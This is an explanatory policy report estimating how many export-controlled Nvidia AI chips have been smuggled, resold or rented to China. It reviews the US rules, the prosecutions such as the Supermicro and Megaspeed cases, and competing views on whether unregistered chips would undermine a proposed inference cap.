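# Smuggled and gray-market AI chips: how many there are and how much AI they could run

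## Export controls, smuggled chips and unregistered capacity

Smuggled AI chips are processors that reach China in breach of US export controls. Since October 2022 the US government has required a license to ship the most powerful AI chips to China, and until January 2026 it refused these licenses by default. Buyers in China have obtained the chips anyway, through shell companies, brokers and resale markets. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s, or about 3% of the world's stock. The range of uncertainty runs from less than half to more than double that estimate.

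For several years, chip smuggling was a matter for customs agents and prosecutors. It now also matters for some proposals to slow AI development by limiting how much computing power anyone may use, because a government can enforce such a limit only on chips it knows about.

### Chips, servers, training and inference

An AI chip, also called an AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. Three generations of its chips are relevant here: the A100 of 2020, the H100 and H200 that followed, and the B200, which Nvidia shipped in large quantities from 2025. Manufacturers such as Supermicro and Dell mount the chips in data center servers, usually eight to a server, along with ordinary processors, cooling and network ports. Smugglers often move whole servers, so a news report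 of 2,000 smuggled chips may well describe 250 servers.

AI companies use the chips for training and inference. In training, the chips process enormous amounts of text or other data to adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which need fast connections because they constantly exchange results. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. One copy of a large model fits on one or a few servers, and separate copies have little need to communicate. Scattered servers are therefore poorly suited to training but much better suited to inference.

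The line between training and inference has blurred somewhat. In reinforcement learning, now a standard stage of training, a model generates many trial answers and developers reinforce the good ones. Generating those answers is inference, even though the purpose is to train the model.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

Some AI chips do several times as much work as others, so researchers convert chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. (An 8-bit operation handles numbers stored in eight binary digits, which is precise enough for much AI work.) A B200 counts as roughly 2.3 to 2.5 H100e, depending on the version, and an A100 counts as less than a third of an H100e. A thousand smuggled B200s therefore have seven or eight times the computing power of a thousand smuggled A100s, and the total in H100e can rise even if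 the number of chips stays the same.

The unit measures only arithmetic. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by a newsletter on Chinese technology, uses it but warns that memory bandwidth, memory capacity and software also determine how useful a chip is. Bandwidth and capacity matter a great deal for inference. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. The arithmetic units often sit idle until the weights arrive, in which case bandwidth, the speed of that reading, limits how fast the model can write. Capacity determines how large a model fits and how many users one server can handle at once.

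Nvidia's specifications show how far the measures can diverge:

| Chip | H100e | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.3 | 40 or 80 | up to 2.0 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 1 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 1 | 141 | 4.8 |
| B200 | 2.3–2.5 | 180–192 | about 8 |

The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, is hard to convert to H100e. ChinaTalk puts legal sales at about 1.5 million units, which come to only 224,000 H100e by arithmetic throughput. By memory bandwidth, however, they would match well over a million H100s, and ChinaTalk judges the H20 arguably better than the H100 at inference. The right figure for a busy inference service is somewhere between the two, because reading long prompts and serving many users at once also require a lot of arithmetic.

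The distortion is smaller for the chips that people mostly smuggle. The B200 exceeds the H100 by about the same factor in memory bandwidth as in arithmetic. The H200 is undervalued because it counts as one H100e but has over 40% more bandwidth. An estimate in H100e is therefore a fair first guide to what smuggled chips can do at inference, though perhaps a little low. It does not work well for comparing them with China's legally bought H20s.

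US regulators use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so dividing a legal threshold in TPP by 15,824 converts it to H100e.

### The controls from 2022 to January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office of the US Commerce Department, announced the first broad controls on October 7, 2022. They covered chips, chipmaking machines, and work on Chinese supercomputers. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS gave military uses, including weapons design and faster battlefield decisions, as its main reason and also cited human rights abuses.

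The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both fast arithmetic and high interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, near copies of the A100 and H100 with the same arithmetic speed but lower interconnect bandwidth. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year that followed.

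BIS closed that gap on October 17, 2023, with the changes described in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). It dropped interconnect bandwidth as a criterion, so slowing a chip's connections no longer exempted it. It added a test of performance density (roughly, arithmetic speed per unit of chip area) to prevent further workarounds. It also began to require a license for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, which could otherwise have bought through a foreign subsidiary. Before the 2023 rules, a Chinese company could simply order an H800, and according to Epoch AI the rules increased the incentive to smuggle.

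Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was slow at arithmetic but had high memory bandwidth. Nvidia could export it there without a license until April 9, 2025, when the government told the company that it needed one. Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Export controls had thus begun to cover memory bandwidth, which H100-equivalents leave out. Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for H20 inventory and purchase commitments.

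The reversal came in July 2025 but restored little trade. Nvidia said on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on August 27, that the government had started reviewing licenses in late July and had granted some, but that no H20s had yet shipped under them. (Nvidia's fiscal years run ahead of the calendar.) China then restricted H20 imports, and according to Epoch AI, sales did not resume. Chinese firms that had relied on the H20 for inference had to find capacity elsewhere, which ChinaTalk lists as one reason smuggling probably grew in 2025.

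In January 2026 BIS went further and opened a legal route to a much stronger chip. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and below 6,500 GB per second of memory bandwidth. The H200 passes both tests. The B200 fails both. An exporter must certify that:

- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received of it;
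- the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them;
- the buyer will screen its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test each shipment before it leaves, if only by sampling.

The applicant must also list remote users based in China and seven other countries. The presumption of denial stayed in place for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China and for chips shipped onward from a third country.

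Few chips have shipped this way so far. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August 2026, Nvidia said licensed H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of its data center revenue. That revenue was $89 billion for the quarter, so the shipments were worth less than $890 million. Nvidia left China out of its data center forecast. BIS tightened other parts of the rules in November 2026.

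### Smuggled, resold, rented and licensed chips

China has at least four kinds of access to American chips, each with a different legal status and paper trail, though news reports often treat them as one.

Smuggling here means physically moving a controlled chip into China without the license US law requires. It normally begins with diversion, in which someone sells the chip to a permitted buyer or place and it then goes on to a forbidden one. The first buyer is often a pass-through company that declares itself the end user but does not intend to use the chips. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an alleged network that had chips delivered to American warehouses, covered the maker's labels with those of an invented brand, and declared the contents as "adapters."

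After chips are smuggled into China, brokers and shops resell them to companies there on a gray market. They can do so fairly openly because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, and reporters have interviewed vendors and seen contracts. The gray-market chips are largely the same ones that were smuggled in, so adding the two totals would count most of them twice. Epoch AI estimates the total once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale, then checks whether the two estimates agree.

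Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centers abroad, such as in Malaysia, and use them over the internet, so the hardware never enters China. ChinaTalk's rough median for such remote access is about 1 million H100e, which is more than its figure for any other source and, by its own account, its most uncertain estimate. US rules generally allowed the practice for most of the period. Since November 19, 2026, they have required a license for chips going to data centers that provide Chinese-headquartered firms with more than 12 million TPP (equivalent to about 760 H100s), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

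Chinese customers also bought chips lawfully. They bought A800s, H800s and H20s while the rules still allowed Nvidia to sell them, and H200s under license in 2026. ChinaTalk puts lawful purchases of foreign chips at about 460,000 H100e, close to its estimate for smuggled chips. Chinese manufacturers, above all Huawei, supply more chips, which US export licensing does not track.

A chip's model does not always show whether it was smuggled. An H800 in a Beijing data center was probably bought lawfully in 2023. An H200 there in 2025 was almost certainly smuggled, but one there in late 2026 may have been exported under a license. A B200 is the clearest case of smuggling, because the January 2026 rule did not create a legal way to export it to China.

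### Why an inference cap depends on the count

The case for limiting inference rests on AI companies' current use of their models to write code and run experiments that help build the next models. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of US technology controls, treats this as a spectrum, with fully autonomous AI research at the far end, not yet possible but perhaps near. When models do the research, how much they can do depends on how many copies run at once and how fast they run, and both depend on inference capacity. An inference cap would limit the computing power that anyone may use to run AI models, especially models that do AI research, and so limit how much research they can do.

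The enforcer of a cap would have to keep a register of chips, set an allowance for each owner and check what the chips are doing. This requires knowing that a chip exists, where it is and who uses it. Unregistered capacity means working chips whose location or user the enforcer does not know, and a cap would not limit them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit the development of superhuman AI, has drafted a treaty that includes such a register. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of this size to that of a well-funded university laboratory, and says the limit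 is meant to catch serious AI development while leaving out most household and personal use. A joint technical body, led at first by the United States and China, would have to approve the sale or transfer of advanced chips.

The MIRI draft restricts training, not inference. Developers need approval and monitoring to train a model using more than 10²² arithmetic operations in total, and training above 10²⁴ is forbidden. Running existing models remains legal, and the inspectors' first task is to tell whether chips are doing inference or training. An inference cap would need the same inventory of chips, plus a limit on quantity, so the 16-chip threshold is a useful guide to how small a group of chips it would have to cover.

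The limit of 16 H100-equivalents (H100e) is very low. One server with eight B200s comes to 18 or 20 H100e and would have to move into a monitored facility. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit and could stay where they are. But if only arithmetic speed counts, the limit also allows more than a hundred H20s, which together hold about eight times as much memory as sixteen H100s.

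A per-cluster threshold works better for limiting training than for limiting inference. Dozens of small, unconnected clusters are of little use for training a leading model, but they can run many copies of a finished model almost as well as a single large cluster can. A thousand owners with two H100 servers each would together hold 16,000 H100e without breaking the rule. An inference cap would need either a lower threshold or some tolerance for the capacity that falls below it.

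Smuggled chips are already outside enforcers' view. Their owners acquired them through false declarations, and any official record places them with a company in Singapore or Thailand that never switched them on. Licensed H200s are at the other extreme, with a named buyer and a list of remote users on file. Rented chips fall in between, because enforcers know which building houses them but may not know who the customer is.

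How much smuggled chips matter also depends on who enforces the cap. If the United States capped only its own companies, every chip in China would fall outside the cap, including Huawei's, and smuggled chips would matter only as an addition to China's total. Rhodium Group has this case in mind when it reports the argument, which it associates with Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls, that the United States can pace itself only if China slows down in parallel. Rhodium Group itself regards closing the "back doors" of smuggling and unregulated remote access as a precondition for any coherent policy. Under a joint agreement of the MIRI type, the Chinese authorities would have to find the smuggled chips on their own territory. They might do this better than Washington could, because gray-market buyers broke no Chinese law by buying and so have less reason to hide from Beijing than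 from BIS, at least until the agreement gives them one. But American inspectors would be relying on a Chinese inventory of goods that US export records place in other countries, and they would want an independent estimate to check it against.

Hidden chips also matter more as the cap gets stricter. If governments cut permitted inference to a tenth of the world's present computing capacity, hidden chips that make up 3% of that capacity would equal 30% of the permitted amount. Their owners could use all of them for the inference that the cap is meant to limit.

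## Three views of how much smuggled chips matter

People who have studied the same evidence disagree about how much smuggled chips matter. Some think they are a tiny part of the world's computing power, and others think they could sustain a serious Chinese AI program. A third view is that smuggling is a large problem but has not defeated the controls, and that renting chips abroad is a comparable gap in them. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Erich Grunewald, 2026) argues along these lines. Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the smuggled total with and what the chips can do once they arrive.

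### The case that smuggling is marginal

This case starts from smuggled chips' small share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that share at about 3%, and even the top of its range, 1.6 million H100e, is only about 7%.

The comparison looks similar in dollars. The largest US chip-smuggling prosecution concerns about $2.5 billion of servers made by Supermicro. Nvidia's revenue was $216 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, and by mid-2026 customers were spending $2.5 billion on its data center products about every three days. The legal stock also keeps growing, so smuggled chips will be a shrinking share of the total unless the smuggled stock grows as fast.

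Nvidia is the main proponent of the remaining premise, that smuggled chips are hard to use. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that smugglers had moved over $1 billion of Nvidia's chips into China in about three months. Nvidia replied that building data centers from such products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically," because it provides service and support only for authorized products, according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, made the same argument to shareholders in June 2026. He said an advanced data center is a single integrated system of hardware, software and networking, and its owner needs continuing support to keep it running, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026).

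Smuggled chips also seem to be widely scattered. Epoch AI cites a vendor who told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. A company with 300 chips and no repair contract can't train a leading model, which takes thousands of chips. If most buyers are like this, the smuggled 3% of the world's computing power does less than 3% of the world's AI work.

No single author makes this whole argument. Epoch AI supplied the 3% figure but does not call smuggling marginal. Nvidia has a commercial reason to play down smuggling, since tighter enforcement could reduce its sales in Southeast Asia. The point about support is stronger for training than for inference. In training, one failed server can interrupt work on thousands of connected chips, while in inference it stops only the copies of the model on that server.

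### How Nvidia's account changed

Nvidia's earlier position was that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," as Huang said in Taipei on May 17, 2025 (Droulers, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*, 2025). He argued that Nvidia's newest systems were too big to hide, since a Grace Blackwell system, which can hold 72 AI chips, weighs nearly two tons. He also said that customers monitored themselves carefully because they wanted to keep buying from Nvidia.

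The weight of these systems was a poor argument against smuggling, because smugglers can choose smaller ones. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* cites people who know the trade, who said that smugglers and their clients preferred eight-chip servers. These people also described "phantom" data centers, which smugglers set up for an inspection, then took apart and shipped to China. Nvidia replied that it had seen nothing to substantiate this.

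Within weeks, in June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Huang later told senators that during inspections Megaspeed seemed to "not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Megaspeed denies smuggling. Even after Nvidia halted those sales, Huang again said on November 20, 2025, that there was no diversion. The same day, the Justice Department announced the arrest of several people for exporting AI technology to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited both events in a June 2026 letter to Nvidia (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

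In 2026 Nvidia mainly argued that smuggling is not worthwhile. After prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder and two other people in March, a company spokesperson called diversion "a losing proposition across the board," without denying that it happens (Tom's Hardware, *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*). In July, investigators searched an Nvidia employee's home and workplace, and the company said "Smuggling is a nonstarter," again without denying that it happens (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*).

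Huang reversed his position in December 2026. House members questioned him under oath behind closed doors on December 1. Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Meeks saying that Huang "now agrees that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China." Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in public, again under oath, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

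In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, though it and the Justice Department are still investigating, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). When Warren challenged him about the earlier denials, Huang answered, "It was not a lie," and said he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

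What Nvidia believed matters for its legal position as well as its reputation. Some export rules depend on what a seller knew, and Warren's letter cites BIS guidance that a seller who proceeds despite unexplained warning signs risks being treated as having known. The testimony is less useful for judging how much is smuggled, because all three views are compatible with some computers being smuggled. Huang could still maintain that data centers built from them are a dead end.

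### The case that smuggling is material

Those who think the flow is material compare smuggled chips with China's computing power rather than the world total, because the controls are meant to limit China's AI. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. At the top of its range, they made up most of it. The median is also about as much computing power as xAI, a leading US company that builds advanced models, had at the time. But the smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, so this comparison shows only that they could support a leading lab if someone brought enough of them together.

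On this view, public cases miss much of the trade. Allegations alone cover nearly 300,000 H100e, which Epoch AI puts at about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public records, examined six months of government records and counted only chips that the available documents explicitly mention. It says its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume of diverted chips."

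The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis puts the flow higher than the prosecutions suggest. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. (A gigawatt is a measure of the electric power that chips draw. By Grunewald's estimate, the servers in the Supermicro case would need a little over 0.1 gigawatts.) Much of the firm's evidence is private, but it also makes an argument from trade statistics:

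1. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there.
2. The two governments count differently. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in China's figures.
3. The servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and the authors say that only AI servers cost that much.
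4. Imports of this kind came to at least $11 billion in 2026.

The 75-fold gap is weak evidence by itself, because ordinary servers passing legally through Malaysia would also create a gap. The price is much better evidence. Some of the $11 billion may be legal trade in H200s. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 of these chips have entered mainland China under the new licenses. In eight-chip servers at $400,000 per server, they would be worth $2 billion, which leaves most of the $11 billion unexplained.

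People who hold this view also answer Nvidia's claim that smuggled hardware is a losing proposition by pointing out that Chinese companies keep buying it. By June 2026, according to The Next Web, a gray-market server with Nvidia's B300, a successor to the B200, cost about $1 million in China, nearly double the US list price. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much for machines they could not run. Moonshot AI, the prominent developer of the Kimi models, may be among the users. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings that show Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers belong to a drone distributor, which got them from an arm of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

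If these premises hold, smuggling gives China a large part of what the controls were meant to deny it. A 2025 working paper by Grunewald and Tim Fist reached a similar judgment. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), the announcement from CNAS, the Washington think tank that released the paper, says smuggling had probably reached a scale that "significantly undermines" US efforts to restrict China's access to advanced AI. Senators of both parties now speak in the same terms. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, opened the December hearing by saying that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut," according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

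### The case that smuggling is one of two large gaps

Grunewald has long thought that smuggling is substantial. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* reports his mid-2025 estimate that smuggled chips made up between a tenth and a half of China's capacity for training AI models in 2024. In his 2026 essay, he estimates that smuggling and remote access together probably supply almost half of the AI computing power available to China.

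A Chinese company that wants restricted chips can have them smuggled in or rent them in a data center abroad, which is generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Megaspeed may have supplied customers both ways. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of the at least 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them. Whether the chips were missing matters little to Grunewald's argument, because Megaspeed bought them to rent to Chinese companies anyway.

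Stopping every smuggled shipment would therefore close only one of the routes, and some buyers would switch to renting. ChinaTalk estimates that renting already supplies more computing power than smuggling. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may even build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The licensing rule of November 2026 restricts large rentals, but it is too early to tell how much of this business will survive.

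This view also holds that the controls still limit China. If smuggling and renting supply almost half of its computing power, more than half still comes from Chinese-made chips and lawful purchases. Epoch AI's estimates that smuggled chips provide 3% of the world's computing power and a third of China's imply that the chips inside China provide only about 9% of the world's. Gray-market prices limit China further, since a company that pays double gets half as many chips for its money. Supporters of this view favor better enforcement, along with rules for rentals. Grunewald and Fist subtitled their 2025 paper a "playbook" for preventing smuggling, which implies that prevention can work.

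It is hard to say how much of the gap between China and the rest of the world is due to the controls, because nobody can observe how many chips China would have without them. Some of the gap is China's own choice, since Beijing restricted imports of the H20 after Washington had agreed to license the chip again. A change of policy in Beijing could narrow the gap without any more smuggling.

### Five points in dispute

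The three views part on five points:

1. How much is documented. Most of the allegations behind Epoch AI's figure of nearly 300,000 H100e remain unproven in court. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up almost nine-tenths of it, and both Megaspeed and Nvidia dispute that Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. Someone who counts only proven deliveries will arrive at a far smaller number.

2. How much is undetected. Epoch AI's range for the share of diversion that has come to light runs from 10% to 80%. Near 80%, the known cases are most of the trade. Near 10%, they are a small sample of it, and the case that smuggling is material becomes much stronger.

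3. What the chips are a share of. The same 660,000 H100e is 3% of the world's computing power, a third of China's and all of one American lab's. An inference cap introduces another comparison, with the amount of computing that the cap would still permit.

4. Whether the chips are usable. Nvidia says they are not, at least at the scale of a modern data center, while gray-market prices suggest that buyers disagree. The answer may differ between training and inference, and between an owner with eight chips and one with 8,000.

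5. How fast the flow can change. Epoch AI found that smuggling grew from 2024 to 2025, partly because tighter rules gave buyers more reason to smuggle, but it notes that the disruption of several large networks may since have reduced it. For 2026, SemiAnalysis finds a sharp rise in the average price of servers reaching China through Southeast Asia, which suggests that more of them contain AI chips. It also cites a report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four countries in the region. An estimate for the end of 2025 could by now be much too low, or the flow behind it could be drying up.

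## How many chips are documented as diverted

Public allegations tallied by Epoch AI cover about 157,000 AI chips (282,000 H100e) said to have gone missing or been sent to China illegally by the end of 2025. Defendants' admissions support only a small part of that total.

The allegations differ a lot in strength. A verdict after trial would be the best support for a number, but none of the large cases has reached one. A guilty plea is nearly as good for what the defendant admits, which may be less than prosecutors allege. An indictment is weaker because prosecutors only have to persuade a grand jury that there is probable cause, and the defense takes no part. Press reports vary the most in quality, with some relying on import totals and others on a broker's account of his own sales.

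The allegations also cover different stages of a chip's route. Some cover only a company's purchase of far more servers than it could use. Others cover shipments to China, and a few extend to chips held by a seller there. A count of suspicious purchases will usually be higher than a count of arrivals in China, because authorities stop some shipments and some chips end up elsewhere.

### The Supermicro case

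The largest case became public in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people with conspiring to send servers to China without a license. Wally Liaw was a co-founder and board member of Supermicro, Steven Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun was an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they had a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers as if for its own use and then send them to customers in China. They allegedly hid this with false documents and thousands of non-working replicas, which inspectors saw in place of the real servers. The servers contained H100s, H200s and B200s, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of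 the indictment.

Prosecutors said Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The only amount they gave for servers that actually went to China was at least $510 million, between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often conflate the two figures. For example, AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) says the defendants conspired to divert the whole $2.5 billion.

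The amount that reached China is probably in between. The $510 million covers only about three weeks of a much longer scheme, and it includes only servers assembled in the United States, while some of Company-1's purchases came from elsewhere. Prosecutors also allege that Company-1 had no capacity to store or use so many servers and that most of them went to China, but they don't give a dollar value for that share. Epoch AI therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the diverted amount in its model.

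Some outside evidence supports the upper part of that range. Grunewald cites a Bloomberg report that the servers went to OBON, a little-known firm in Bangkok. Running them would have taken more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, a large share of the few hundred megawatts in all of Thailand.

Epoch AI estimates about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, for the full $2.5 billion, assuming half of the chips are B200s. That is about $31,000 per chip, or $250,000 for a server with eight. The price looks reasonable, since a dealer in another prosecution allegedly ordered 27 restricted servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 71,000 chips.

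The estimate depends more on the mix of chips than on their price. If all 80,000 had been H100s and H200s, they would equal 80,000 H100e instead of 141,000. At Epoch AI's average price and mix, the $510 million that prosecutors specifically trace to China would be about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100e.

### One guilty plea and a new indictment

Sun has admitted taking part. He signed a plea agreement in September 2026, according to *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026), and entered the plea in court on October 8. AsiaOne lists four counts: conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The March indictment charged him with only the first three.

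The plea establishes that a smuggling conspiracy existed and that Sun belonged to it. It does much less to establish how many servers reached China, because none of these offenses depends on the quantity. The $2.5 billion is still an allegation. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Sun's sentencing is due in September 2027. Chang is a fugitive, and Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Liaw's trial is the most likely occasion for a court to examine the figures.

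Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. The company blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its compliance process, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Whether its management knew has little effect on the chip count, because Supermicro's sales records should show how many servers it sold to Company-1. The dispute is over where the servers went next.

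On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment that replaces the first one and adds a defendant, Sam Shao, who owns and runs a Chinese electronics company. Shao allegedly financed purchases of Nvidia servers, arranged to ship them to China, and used his companies to hide the real buyers. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) identifies those buyers as Megaspeed and customers in China. Shao is also a fugitive.

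The charges appear to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). The link is still an allegation. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, and they have not accused Nvidia or its chief executive of taking part.

### The chips Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed

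Until December, the main evidence against Megaspeed was a gap of about 50,000 chips between its reported imports and what Nvidia found in its audit. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, and Nvidia found servers and racks with the equivalent of about 86,000.

Smuggling would explain such a gap, but the chips might also have been in storage, or another company in the region might have taken them over. Nvidia now gives storage as the explanation. It bases its later claim to have located "substantially" all of the chips on visits to more Megaspeed warehouses, and Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia "counted every one." Nvidia has not said how many it found in those warehouses, as Grunewald points out, so nobody outside the company can recalculate the gap.

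There is also some reason to doubt the original count. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, and two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers, according to Bloomberg reporting that Grunewald cites. If those two are right, even the 86,000 could be too high. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly fooled inspectors with replicas. This isn't evidence that anyone did the same at Megaspeed, but it does mean that seeing boxes in a warehouse is weaker proof than seeing the chips run.

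In November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments said they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, The Straits Times reports. Megaspeed denies smuggling and said that month that it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has procedures for complying with US export controls.

The superseding indictment also describes alleged purchases for Megaspeed through other companies. Supermicro's compliance staff had put a hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025, but prosecutors allege that Liaw kept helping Shao buy servers for it, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Liaw allegedly told a broker to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, with Megaspeed as the real customer. Some of these were to contain Blackwell-generation chips, which include the B200, as Farrell notes.

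At eight chips per server, that order would come to at least 8,000 chips, about a sixth of the 50,000 in dispute, and those 8,000 may not be among the 50,000. So the indictment makes it more believable that Megaspeed was involved in smuggling, but it does not explain the gap in the audit.

Epoch AI includes all 50,000 chips in its tally and assumes that 80% are B200s, for a total of about 111,000 H100e. If only half were B200s, as it assumes in its Supermicro entry, the total would be about 88,000 H100e. Its estimate of total smuggling allows for anywhere from zero to 50,000 of these chips having gone to China. The tally therefore shows the most that the audit gap could represent, and Epoch AI itself expects a lower figure.

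### Smaller prosecutions

The clearest case with a definite number is that of Hao Global, a Texas company. The Justice Department announced the case in December 2025 as part of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, after the company and its owner had pleaded guilty. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s that are believed to have reached China. The government's figure was at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, but it included attempted exports as well as completed ones. At $30,000 per chip, that would be more than 5,000 chips, about three times Epoch AI's count.

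Two entries come from Singapore. One involves Aperia, which was among the earliest companies in Southeast Asia to become an official Nvidia cloud partner. Its chief executive allegedly ran a smuggling scheme but has pleaded not guilty, according to Grunewald. Singapore prosecutors have also charged a man named Li Ming. Epoch AI puts the Aperia case at about 10,000 H100s, worth $250 million, and the Li Ming case at about 5,600, worth $140 million. Both work out to exactly $25,000 per chip, so the chip counts appear to be converted from dollar amounts.

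Singapore prosecutors have charged the men with fraud, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment. They don't have to show where the servers ended up to prove this. Convictions would strengthen the evidence of diversion but would not establish that 15,600 chips reached China.

The tally also includes two small American cases. Epoch AI attributes about 1,600 H100s to ALX Solutions, a California company, and 400 older A100s to a case involving Janford Realtor, a Florida company. US prosecutors brought charges in both cases in 2025. Epoch AI leaves out attempts it knows failed, so smugglers tried to move more chips than these figures show.

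Other cases have appeared since Epoch AI published its tally in April 2026. On October 1, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company called EarthMade. He faces three counts involving more than $300 million of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Lui and others allegedly bought servers in 2023 and 2024 and sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that two shipping companies in Malaysia allegedly paid EarthMade over $176 million in the first ten months of 2024.

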